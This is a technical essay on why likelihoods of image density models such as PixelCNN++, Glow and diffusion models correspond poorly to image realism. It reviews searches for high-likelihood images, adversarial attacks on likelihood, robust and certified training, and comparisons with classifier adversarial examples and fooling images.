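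A model that encodes a house number in thousands of bits fewer than it should still has an error in its density, and detection results alone can't measure the size of that error. Poor detection doesn't by itself imply such an error, because an accurate density model can also be a poor detector, as in the example with two normal curves. The paradox also remains a problem for designers of detectors. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) cites it as a reason to replace the overall likelihood with many separate likelihoods for parts of the input.

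### Scores of a model's own samples

Meng and colleagues' claim is about a model's own samples, so scores for blank squares, house numbers or another model's samples cannot show whether it is true.

Nalisnick and colleagues tried estimating the model's entropy from its own samples, but their typicality test worked markedly better when they used the average score of the training images instead. This suggests that the samples and the training images had different average scores, but it doesn't show which average was higher or whether the worse-looking samples caused the difference.

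The rankings by Krusinga and colleagues give more direct evidence about individual samples. They generated 50,000 images with a GAN and picked out those with the lowest estimated density. For both digits and CIFAR-10, these were highly irregular, while random samples looked much better. Similarly, when a GAN drew birds from written captions, normal-looking birds ranked highest and strange ones lowest. Unrealistic samples therefore tended to have low densities, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues describe. But the comparison was by eye and covered only the extremes. A PixelCNN++ could also behave differently, because a GAN concentrates its images on a thin surface in pixel space and doesn't generate them one value at a time.

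Pixel scores also can't be applied to recent generators that predict codes, because the likelihood of a code sequence covers only the information that the tokenizer kept. A tokenizer that discards fine texture could weaken the advantage of smooth images. He and colleagues found that a higher likelihood did not guarantee a closer match to the original, but their sequences contained codes copied from photographs, so the experiment didn't measure the likelihood of free samples.

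A simple, direct test would be to draw 1,000 samples from a PixelCNN++, have people sort them into a better and a worse half without seeing their likelihoods, and compare the average likelihood of each half. If the samples' likelihoods vary about as much as those of photographs, a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension would probably be detectable. The comparison would also need to be between samples of similar compressed size, because a smeared sample could otherwise get a high likelihood just for being smooth, as a blank square does.

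## Images found by searching for high likelihood

Researchers have searched for high-likelihood images by changing an image's pixels step by step. They have also searched in the opposite direction, lowering a photograph's likelihood as far as possible with a change too small to notice.

### Following the gradient in PixelCNN++

For each pixel, the gradient of the log-likelihood measures how fast the log-likelihood changes as that pixel gets brighter. Dalal and colleagues took a PixelCNN++ trained on handwritten digits and repeatedly moved all the pixels of an image along this gradient. They started from three real test digits, three images of random noise, and a black, a grey and a white image.

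All nine images accumulated noise. The noise images and the grey one also developed lines that looked like pen strokes close up but never joined into digits. The real digits still looked the same, but after a few steps their score rose from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension. The search was supposed to lower this score and so make the images more likely, but it made the digits far less likely.

A low likelihood is reasonable for the altered digits, because real digits in this dataset rarely have faint specks all over the background. The background of a digit is exactly black, and a good model should give any other value there a tiny probability. Under a logistic curve centred on 0 with width 0.1, the value 0 takes 0.01 bits to encode and the value 3 takes 36, although nobody would see the difference. Dalal and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that likelihood has no bearing on the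 quality of an image.

Dalal and colleagues suspect that the search went the wrong way because the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that no single step size suits every pixel. The logistic curves support this. Far from the centre of a curve of width $s$, the log-probability changes by about $1/s$ nats per brightness level. The gradient is therefore about 10 for a background pixel one level from the centre of a curve of width 0.1, and about 0.5 for a pixel 12 levels from the centre of a curve of width 2. With a step size of 1, the second pixel moves half a level towards the centre of its curve. The first jumps ten levels and lands nine levels off on the other side, which raises its negative log-probability from 7 bits to 123. A digit image is mostly background, so a few steps like this could greatly reduce its likelihood.

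They also assumed that a real digit should already be at a local peak of the likelihood. But typical samples from a distribution need not be near a peak, as the Gaussian centred on a grey image shows, so even a search that worked properly would probably have changed the digits.

### The vanishing-gradient argument

Dalal and colleagues offer a different, general explanation for the failure. If images lie on a thin surface, a powerful model puts all its probability there. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so it gives no direction to an optimiser that starts away from the surface.

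Their example has two dimensions. The first coordinate $x_1$ is always 0 and the second follows a standard normal distribution, so the data lie on a vertical line. They trained MADE, the small autoregressive network that Meng and colleagues used on rings, to output a normal curve cut into bins. For a curve of width $s$ centred on 0 and bins that extend $h$ to either side, the probability for the first coordinate is

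$$P(x_1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 + h}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1 - h}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. As training narrows the curve, $P$ approaches 1 for $x_1$ between $-h$ and $h$ and 0 outside. It changes only near the two edges, and their map of the gradient shows exactly this: two thin bright strips with nothing on either side.

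The argument holds for the probability but not for its logarithm, which the search is supposed to increase. Outside the bin, $\log P$ falls roughly as $-(x_1 - h)^2/(2s^2)$, so its slope gets steeper with distance. With $h = 0.5$ and $s = 0.01$, the gradient at $x_1 = 1$ is about 5,000 nats per unit and points toward the data. However, $P$ is around $10^{-545}$ there, which a computer rounds to zero, so a program that computes $P$ before taking the logarithm can't recover the gradient. This numerical precision problem could explain the dark areas of the map, but a more careful formula avoids it.

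This explanation also fits the digits poorly. A vanishing gradient would have left them unchanged, but they got worse within a few steps, which suggests that the gradients were too steep for the step size.

### A network that learned to draw lines

The same team tried using likelihood to train an image-translation network. CycleGAN, an earlier method, learns to turn images of one kind into another without matched pairs. It trains one network for each direction, penalises them when translating an image there and back fails to restore it, and uses discriminators to keep the translations realistic. Dalal and colleagues replaced the discriminators with density models. To translate coloured digits into ordinary ones, for example, a network had to produce images with a high likelihood under a fixed PixelCNN++ while keeping enough information to reconstruct the coloured originals.

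The round trips became perfect, but the translations were patterns of lines. Their average score improved from about 8 bits per dimension to 3 and then stopped, compared with about 0.8 for real digits. Dalal and colleagues suspect that the network was storing the information for the return trip in fine detail. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network still failed to produce digits when they either removed the round-trip penalty or blurred the translations. Even when they started from networks already trained with CycleGAN, further training on likelihood added faint lines to the background.

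A similar search on a classifier would probably find an input that gets a confident wrong label, since optimisers usually can. Here the search failed, because the density model correctly ranked the line patterns, at 3 bits per dimension, as far less likely than real digits.

### Searching one value at a time

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tried to clean up images that an attacker had altered to mislead a classifier. They aimed to raise each image's likelihood without changing any colour value by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. They first used a standard gradient-based optimiser, L-BFGS-B, on ten altered CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 random starting points for each. Most attempts ended with a lower likelihood than that of the altered photograph.

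A greedy search worked much better. It goes through the colour values in the order a PixelCNN predicts them. At each step it computes the probabilities of all 256 possible values, given the values already chosen, and picks the most probable one within $\epsilon$ of the original. The resulting images had clearly higher likelihoods than the altered photographs, but lower likelihoods than the clean photographs.

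Greedy search doesn't generally find the most probable image, because choosing the most probable value at one step can make later values harder to predict. Suppose the first value is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. After a 0, the second value is equally likely to be any of ten, but after a 1, only one second value is possible. Greedy search starts with 0 and ends with a pair of probability 0.06, although the pair that starts with 1 has probability 0.4.

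Song and colleagues blame the "rugged gradient landscape" of PixelCNN for the failure of L-BFGS-B. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, found that gradient search does raise the likelihood once the model describes each colour value with a mixture of logistic curves, as in PixelCNN++, instead of 256 separate probabilities. The chain rule suggests why. The gradient for the value $x_i$ is

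$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first term measures how well the value of $x_i$ fits the model's prediction for it, and the sum measures its effect on later predictions. If the model outputs 256 separate probabilities, $x_i$ only selects one of them, so the first term provides no gradient with respect to $x_i$. A gradient-based optimiser then uses only the sum, and may move $x_i$ to an implausible value because that makes later pixels slightly easier to predict. If the model uses logistic curves instead, the first term does provide a gradient.

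They can't be sufficient, because Dalal and colleagues also used PixelCNN++. Several differences between the two experiments could matter. Uesato and colleagues kept every value within 16 levels of its starting point and used photographs, which have fewer perfectly flat areas than digits. For their attacks they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each pixel. If they used it in this experiment too, it would have reduced the problem of a single step size.

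Using gradient search, Uesato and colleagues also found slightly altered photographs that a classifier mislabels and that have a higher likelihood than the originals under an autoregressive model. These images still look like the original photographs. The line patterns look wrong, but they score worse than real digits. None of the three teams reports a search that started from noise and ended with an unrealistic image more likely than real ones, although such images exist, such as blank images.

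### Lowering the likelihood of a photograph under a flow

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) attacked two normalizing flows, Glow and RealNVP, both to raise and to lower the likelihood they assign to images. It used projected gradient descent, a standard attack on classifiers. Each step moves every colour value in the direction that raises or lowers the likelihood, as desired, then clips its total change to at most $\epsilon$ brightness levels.

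A barely visible perturbation with $\epsilon = 8$ raised a photograph of a frog from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Storing white noise without a model would take only 8 bits per dimension.

Pope and colleagues work out what such an attack does to a Gaussian, the simplest case of a flow. Let the Gaussian have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $K$. Adding a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ lowers its log-density by

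$$\delta^\top K^{-1}(x - \mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top K^{-1}\delta.$$

The first term averages to zero over all images if the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to each. For the second, split $\delta$ into components $\delta_i$ along the eigenvectors of $K$, which are patterns that vary independently of each other, with variances $\lambda_i$. The average loss is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

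If the length of $\delta$ is limited to $\epsilon$, the loss is largest when $\delta$ lies entirely along the pattern with the smallest variance. It then equals $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$.

In photographs, overall brightness varies a great deal, while rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels varies little. Suppose their standard deviations are 50 and 0.5. A change of length 4 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.003 nats if it is in brightness and by 32 nats if it is in the alternation, ten thousand times as much. The change of a given length that lowers the likelihood most is therefore a faint, fine texture, which people hardly notice.

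This also explains much of the gap between how far a search can raise an image's likelihood and how far it can lower it. A typical image under a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions is only about 0.72 bits per dimension below the peak, so no search can raise its score by more than that, while the score can be lowered without limit.

The same attack on RealNVP raised the average score of celebrity portraits from 2.9 bits per dimension to 14.3 after 10 steps and 24.9 after 50. Random noise of the same maximum size raised it only to 5.8. The score was still rising at the highest step count tested, so the worst case is probably higher.

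Autoregressive models also have steep directions, because they predict smooth areas with narrow curves, but how far the likelihood falls depends on the tails of those curves. If a value is eight levels off and the width is 0.1, its negative log-likelihood is about 4,000 bits under a normal curve and about 108 under a logistic curve. Mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into every prediction would limit this to 14.6 bits for any value, making a score of 150 impossible, and would add at most 0.015 bits per dimension to an ordinary photograph's score. Extreme scores like the frog's therefore depend partly on how a model handles improbable values, which maximum likelihood training on clean photographs hardly tests.

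### Raising the likelihood of noise

An attack that raises the likelihood of an unrealistic image is closer to what Meng and colleagues describe. Pope and colleagues started from images of uniform random noise and, with $\epsilon = 8$, raised the likelihood of one until it took only 4.2 bits per dimension, which they consider comparable to ordinary photographs. But CIFAR-10 test photographs average 3.4 under the same model, so the altered noise is still about 2,500 bits less likely than the average photograph. It falls within the range of ordinary images only if their scores vary as widely under this model as they do under PixelCNN++.

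Simple counting shows that an attack of this size could not do much better against an autoregressive model. The probabilities of all images add up to 1, so at most $2^{cD}$ images can have a score of $c$ bits per dimension or better. Each of them is within eight levels of at most $17^D$ other images, because each value can differ in 17 ways. There are $256^D$ possible noise images, so the share from which the attack can reach a score of $c$ is at most

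$$\frac{17^D \cdot 2^{cD}}{256^D} = 2^{-(3.91 - c)D}.$$

For any score clearly better than 3.91, that share is practically zero. For 2.92, the score of an average photograph under PixelCNN++, it is at most $2^{-3049}$. The limit allows most noise images to reach 2.92 only if an attacker can change values by at least 17 levels. It doesn't strictly apply to flows, whose density at single points can be arbitrarily high, but the score of 4.2 is close to it.

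This limit does not apply to attacks on classifiers. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1 over the labels for each image, not over the images, so it can label every noise image "ostrich" with 99 per cent confidence.

### Training density models to resist

Adversarial training is the usual defence for classifiers. At every training step, it attacks the current images and trains the model on the altered versions. In Pope and colleagues' analysis of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the attack pushes each image directly away from the mean. Refitting to the altered images keeps the mean and enlarges the variance. If repeated rounds multiply the variance by $r$, the loss from an attack shrinks by the same factor, but the average log-likelihood of clean images in $n$ dimensions falls by

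$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\ln r + \frac{1}{r} - 1\right).$$

With 3,072 dimensions, halving the damage worsens the log-likelihood by 0.14 bits per dimension, and quartering it worsens it by 0.46. The defence fails if the attacker adds the same change to every image, because refitting then only shifts the mean and the attacker can repeat the change with the same effect.

The table compares Glow models trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and a hybrid that uses equal numbers of clean and altered images. Scores are averages on CIFAR-10 test images, in bits per dimension.

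| Training | Clean images | Changed by up to 1 brightness level | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Changing each pixel value by one level can almost double the ordinary model's score. Adversarial training nearly removes this sensitivity but raises the score on clean photographs by 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. Hybrid training makes the model almost as robust and raises the clean score by only 0.2 bits per dimension. On photographs of bedrooms, hybrid training raised the clean score more, from 2.4 to 2.9.

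The trade-off between robustness and likelihood on clean images, which Pope and colleagues call fundamental, is unavoidable for a single Gaussian but not for density models in general. An equal mixture of the ordinary and the adversarially trained Glow is at most one bit worse in total, on any image, than the better of the two. It would therefore average about 3.4 bits per dimension on clean photographs and no more than about 5.8 under attack, provided that the attack on the robust model found its real worst case. Adding a robust component can thus protect against attacks with very little loss of likelihood, just as adding a white-noise component can ruin samples with very little loss. The extra 0.2 bits per dimension from hybrid training would then reflect the limits of one network and its training.

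### Certified bounds

A model that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, trained a variational autoencoder with a guarantee that covers every change to the input up to a given size. Their method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on the values at each layer of the network. For example, if two inputs $a$ and $b$ can each change by at most 0.1, then $2a - b$ can change by at most 0.3. Repeating this through the network gives a lower bound on the model's score.

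A variational autoencoder can't compute its exact log-likelihood, so it uses a lower bound called the ELBO. Condessa and Kolter's floor lies below the ELBO of every altered image, so it is also guaranteed to lie below the image's log-likelihood. They then trained the model to raise the floor. Higher scores are better in the table, and brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Change covered in training | Digits, clean | Digits, guaranteed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, guaranteed |
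|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −28.4 | – | −76.1 | – |
| 0.01 | −32.4 | −36.1 | −92.7 | −111.6 |
| 0.1 | −43.4 | −54.5 | −138.6 | −296.5 |

In a test on ten digits, an attack of size 0.1 lowered the ordinary model's score from −28.3 to −114.0. The score of the model trained to withstand changes of that size fell only from −41.3 to −50.1. Making the likelihood more robust didn't improve the samples. That model's digits were less sharp than the ordinary model's, and the more robust CIFAR-10 models produced blurs.

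The guarantee covers only attacks that lower the likelihood. Condessa and Kolter leave attacks that raise it for future work, partly because it is hard to define the set of all images that don't belong. A lower bound also can't rule out that the likelihood of such an image is too high. An autoregressive model computes its likelihood exactly, so the same interval method could in principle give both upper and lower bounds, though the intervals might become too wide to be useful over thousands of predictions.

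### The densest images of diffusion models

Searches of diffusion models have been more successful at finding unrealistic images. These models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns photographs into noise. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of images at noise level $t$. A sampler starts from pure noise and runs the equation

$$dx = \big[f(t)\,x - g(t)^2\,\nabla \log p_t(x)\big]\,dt + g(t)\,dW$$

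backwards to $t = 0$. Here $f$ and $g$ are fixed functions, the network supplies the gradient $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, and $dW$ is fresh random noise.

Karczewski and colleagues run this sampler as usual down to a chosen noise level and leave out the random term from there on. For Gaussian data, this gives almost exactly the most probable clean image given the noisy one. For photographs, they use it as an approximation because an exact search would take at least 6,000 times as much computation per step on CIFAR-10. The images they found therefore have very high probability density, but probably not the highest possible.

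One test on CIFAR-10 started from images at several noise levels and completed each one with the search and with 512 ordinary sampling runs. None of the ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the search result. The images found by the search were blurry, with much less detail than the ordinary samples.

Larger models of faces, churches and everyday objects produced blank images when the random term disappeared early, at a high noise level. When it disappeared at moderate levels, the images looked like cartoon drawings, and at low levels they looked like blurry photographs. All three kinds of image tended to have higher likelihoods than ordinary samples, even though the training sets contain no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on compressed images instead of pixels, behaved similarly.

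The Gaussian explains the blurry and blank images. Given a noisy image, its most probable clean image is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. A little noise hides only fine texture, which averages out to a smooth surface. Heavy noise hides nearly everything, so the average is close to the mean of the whole dataset. The Gaussian doesn't fully explain the cartoons, because they keep sharp outlines that averaging would soften.

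Ordinary gradient ascent on a Gaussian also removes fine texture first. A search of length $\tau$ multiplies the component with variance $\lambda_i$ by $e^{-\tau/\lambda_i}$, so it shrinks low-variance components fastest, and these are also the components in which adding faint texture lowers the likelihood most. With the earlier standard deviations of 50 for brightness and 0.5 for the alternation between neighbouring pixels, a search of length 1 removes 0.04 per cent of the brightness and 98 per cent of the alternation. Each component's deviation from the mean lowers the log-likelihood by half a nat on average, whatever its variance, so removing the finer half of 3,072 components gains 768 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension.

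Karczewski and colleagues tested this by blurring 192 portraits at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and more blur raised it further. Across all 1,344 original and blurred portraits, likelihood had a 97 per cent correlation with PNG file size, and images with smaller files were more likely. Most of the variation comes from the blurring, so the correlation is weak evidence about differences among untouched portraits. Karczewski and colleagues also cite Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024), who found that pasting a grey patch into an image raises its likelihood under a flow model.

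Much of this should carry over to autoregressive models. PixelCNN++ also gives its highest likelihoods to flat images, and Serrà and colleagues found a similarly close link between its scores and compressed size. Cartoons could plausibly get high likelihoods too. In a made-up example, nine tenths of a cartoon's colour values lie in flat areas and take 0.1 bits each, while the rest lie on outlines and take 8 bits each. The average is 0.89 bits per dimension, far below the 2.92 of a photograph. But a search would still have to find such an image by changing pixels, and the model's prediction for each pixel depends on the earlier ones.

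If ordinary sampling practically never produces the cartoons and blurs, as the comparison with 512 ordinary samples suggests, they can't be the unrealistic samples that Meng and colleagues observed in autoregressive models.

### Low temperature and empty text

Autoregressive models have a simple way to favour high likelihood during sampling. Each prediction $p(v)$ is replaced with

$$\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}},$$

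where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is ordinary sampling. Lower temperatures make probable values more probable still, and as $T$ approaches 0 the model always picks the most probable value, which is the greedy search of Song and colleagues without the limit on changes. For a coin that gives 1 a tenth of the time, a temperature of 0.5 lowers that chance to 1.2 per cent. A thousand flips then contain about 12 ones instead of 100 and cost 191 bits instead of 469 under the original probabilities. Moderate cooling is thus enough to move samples well outside the typical set.

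There is little evidence from images here. Song and colleagues warn that if $\epsilon$ is too large, their search will turn every image into the same "mode image", but they don't describe that image. For diffusion models, Karczewski and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2024), who relate a sampler's temperature to the density of its samples and find that the sampler can produce cartoon-like images.

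The same tendency is clearer in text models, where the most probable output is often empty or repetitive. A phrase that has already occurred three times is likely to occur again, so each further copy lowers the text's likelihood less, just as each further pixel of a flat surface does in an image. An empty text can have an even higher likelihood, because only the decision to stop lowers it, whereas each of a black image's 3,072 values lowers the image's likelihood a little. Yoshida and colleagues mostly solved the problem by fixing the length of the output, but this does nothing for images, because all images from one model already have the same number of pixels. The nearest equivalent would be to search only among images whose compressed size matches that of an ordinary photograph.

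## Comparison with adversarial examples of classifiers

Meng and colleagues compare unrealistic samples with adversarial examples, although people usually find adversarial examples by searching for them and nobody searched for these samples. Fooling images, which are unrecognisable pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence, have more in common with the samples than adversarial examples do.

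| | Altered photograph | Fooling image | Unrealistic sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the error | a confident wrong label | a confident label where there is no object | a likelihood far above the true probability |
| Where the image comes from | a photograph plus a small change | noise or an artificial pattern | the density model itself |
| Is it near a real image? | yes | no | usually not |
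| Did anyone search for it? | yes | usually, though random noise can be enough | no |
| What the right answer would be | the photograph's own label | no label, or equal probabilities for all labels | a much lower likelihood, but nobody knows how much lower |

Meng and colleagues adapt randomized smoothing, a defence that protects a classifier against small changes to real inputs. How far the unrealistic images are from real ones therefore matters for this remedy.

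### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that fool classifiers. For each class, the algorithm kept the image to which the classifier had given the highest probability so far. At each step it made random changes to one of these images, and the changed image replaced the kept image of any class for which the classifier gave it a higher probability. With a classifier of handwritten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

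A classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels individually, the median confidence was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. The median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations when the algorithm instead evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position. These formulas tend to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns.

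Many of these patterns contain a recognisable part of the object. The image labelled as a baseball, for example, has red stitching on a white background. The parts often repeat, and in many images, removing some copies slightly lowered the classifier's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the global structure of objects. Poor samples from autoregressive models can have the same fault, as those from the small-window version of PixelCNN++ did.

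Random noise can fool a classifier without any search for a fooling image. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted any label with a probability above 0.5 as an error. The classifier made this error on 98.35 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8 per cent. A CIFAR-10 classifier made the same error on 93.4 per cent of noise images, and about half of its false labels were "frog".

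Density models generally give white noise very low likelihoods, as they should. Their own samples are a harder test, because sampling favours images to which the model wrongly gives high likelihood, much as an adversarial search favours images that a classifier gets wrong. Sampling doesn't favour a separate classifier's mistakes, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) notes that random samples are unlikely to be adversarial for a classifier unless someone trains the generative model to produce such images.

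"Confidence" also means something different for the two kinds of model. A classifier's 99.99 per cent is a high probability in itself, whereas the likelihood of an average photograph, $2^{-8970}$, is high only in comparison with other images. An autoregressive model is most like a classifier when it makes a single prediction. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to 256 possible values for the next colour, much as a classifier assigns them to labels. If the pixels drawn so far look like no photograph, they act as a fooling image for that prediction, and the network may still give one value a probability near 1. But if those pixels never occur together in photographs, the true probability of the next value is undefined (zero divided by zero), so there is no right answer to compare the prediction with.

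### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples as the sum of many tiny effects. A linear classifier multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score grows by

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

where $\eta$ is the change and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Take 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, an average weight of 0.1 and a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The score then grows by about 9.6, which multiplies the odds of the chosen label by about 15,000.

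The signs of the changes have to line up with those of the weights. Changes with random signs mostly cancel, typically shifting the score by only about 0.17 if all the weights are the same size. Song and colleagues found a similar difference with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Random changes of up to 8 levels lowered its accuracy from 92 to 87 per cent, whereas an iterative gradient attack with the same limit lowered it to zero.

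Small effects also add up in a density model. Suppose that photographs vary independently along 1,000 thin directions in pixel space, and that an image moves by three standard deviations in each. Under a Gaussian model, the average loss of log-likelihood is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{3^2}{2} = 4{,}500 \text{ nats},$$

or about 2.1 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. If the standard deviation along each direction is half a brightness level, the whole change amounts to less than one level for a typical colour value, so few people would notice it.

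Unlike the classifier's score, this loss depends on squares, so the signs of the changes don't matter. In the same example, adding or subtracting one level at random from every colour value would lower the log-likelihood by about 2,000 nats. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) tested real density models with random changes of this size. The altered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but their likelihoods were far lower. The paper concludes that the learned densities put too much weight on the last bits of each colour value.

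Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation therefore works well for photographs that lose likelihood, but Meng and colleagues describe the reverse error, in which unrealistic images get high likelihood. Moving a typical photograph to the mean along all 1,000 thin directions would raise its log-likelihood by only about 500 nats. The result would still look like the photograph, with some of its faint texture gone, so aligned small changes can't turn a photograph into a meaningless sample.

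### Regions without training data

The region of pixel space that a classifier assigns to a class can be far larger than the region occupied by real photographs of that class. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an image deep inside the larger region can get a confident label without resembling anything in the class. To counter this, they added such fooling images to the training set as a separate class. On digits, an evolutionary algorithm still found new fooling images with 99.99 per cent confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence for fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent.

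A density model has less freedom than a classifier to give unrealistic images high scores, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over all images. Nguyen and colleagues expected that a generative model could expose fooling images by their low probability $p(x)$, but at the time they knew of no generative model that scaled well enough to ImageNet to test this. Later measurements support their idea for static, which density models score as very unlikely. The idea is doubtful for the repetitive patterns, because images that compress well tend to get high likelihoods.

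The requirement that the probabilities of all images add up to 1 also doesn't constrain an autoregressive model's predictions in contexts that no photograph contains. The model meets this requirement if the 256 probabilities at each step add up to 1, whatever it predicts after an impossible pixel. The training photographs constrain those predictions no more than they constrain a classifier's label for an image of static. The missing-data explanation therefore applies almost unchanged to the later part of a sample that has already gone wrong. It allows the model to make confident predictions there but doesn't imply that it will.

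### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they define a feature as a function $f$ of the image, and call it useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

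$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Features that are useful but fail this test are non-robust, and a classifier trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid them.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a training set in which only non-robust features could help a classifier. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph very slightly so that an existing classifier gave it another label, then stored it under that label. For example, an altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person but is labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

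| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, one fixed new label for each class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The last row is the strongest evidence, because the visible features in that training set point to the wrong class and can only lower the score.

Researchers dispute how invisible these features are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did much better than chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that don't exploit such features,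 so the features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a classifier made of two Gaussian density models, one for each class, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The log-odds for the first class are $2x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, which determines how much a small change lowers an image's density, also determines how much that change shifts the log-odds.

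Suppose classes A and B differ in brightness and in the strength of a faint pattern. Brightness averages 25 levels above mid-grey in A and 25 below in B, with a standard deviation of 50. The pattern averages 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For an average member of A, brightness contributes 0.5 nats of evidence and the pattern contributes 2, so the odds are about 12 to 1 for A. Shifting the pattern by one level, from 0.5 to −0.5, changes its contribution to −2, which makes the odds about 4.5 to 1 for B.

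The new label is correct under the true distribution, because images with this brightness and pattern come from B more often. A person who notices only brightness would call it an error. The density of the image, summed over both classes, falls by less than 0.4 nats, so even a perfect density model would give no reason to flag it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, this vulnerability is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction.

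In an image density model, the counterpart of hidden features is fine texture, which accounts for most of the bits whether or not people notice it. Hidden features are therefore a better explanation than aligned changes or missing data for why likelihood is a poor measure of realism, but they don't explain why sampling fails to produce an object.

### How PixelCNN scores images that fool a classifier

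The analogy does not mean that the same images mislead both kinds of model, because an image that fools a classifier does not necessarily get a suspiciously high likelihood from an autoregressive model. Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then scored test photographs that an attacker had changed by up to 8 brightness levels to mislead a separate classifier. All four attacks lowered the likelihoods.

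They turned this into a detector by comparing each image with the training set. If $T$ of the $N$ training images have a likelihood no higher than that of the new image, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

With 50,000 training images and $T = 499$, the p-value is 0.01. The p-values of clean test photographs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while those of attacked photographs were spread very unevenly. The detector worked best on attacks that make larger changes.

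Song and colleagues propose that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because these lie in low-probability regions, where training data are scarce. Their own control weakens this explanation, because random pixel changes of up to 8 levels also made the photographs much less likely under PixelCNN, yet the classifier still labelled 87 per cent of them correctly. A low likelihood mainly shows that the fine texture has been disturbed. Adversarial examples don't always have low likelihoods either. When Uesato and colleagues searched for images that were both adversarial and likely, they found some with higher likelihoods than the original photographs.

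The result shows that classifiers and PixelCNNs fail on different images. A classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph to which a PixelCNN assigns a low likelihood, while a PixelCNN assigns high likelihoods to unaltered blank squares. This doesn't refute Meng and colleagues, who compare the two kinds of error but don't claim that the same image causes both.

Song and colleagues built a defence on this finding, called PixelDefend, which uses their greedy search to raise the likelihood of an incoming image before a classifier labels it. For attacks of up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10, they report that PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier reached 46 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 32 per cent for the best earlier defence they tested. Combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier raised this to 70 per cent. Uesato and colleagues later used stronger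 attacks to cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75 per cent to below 10 per cent.

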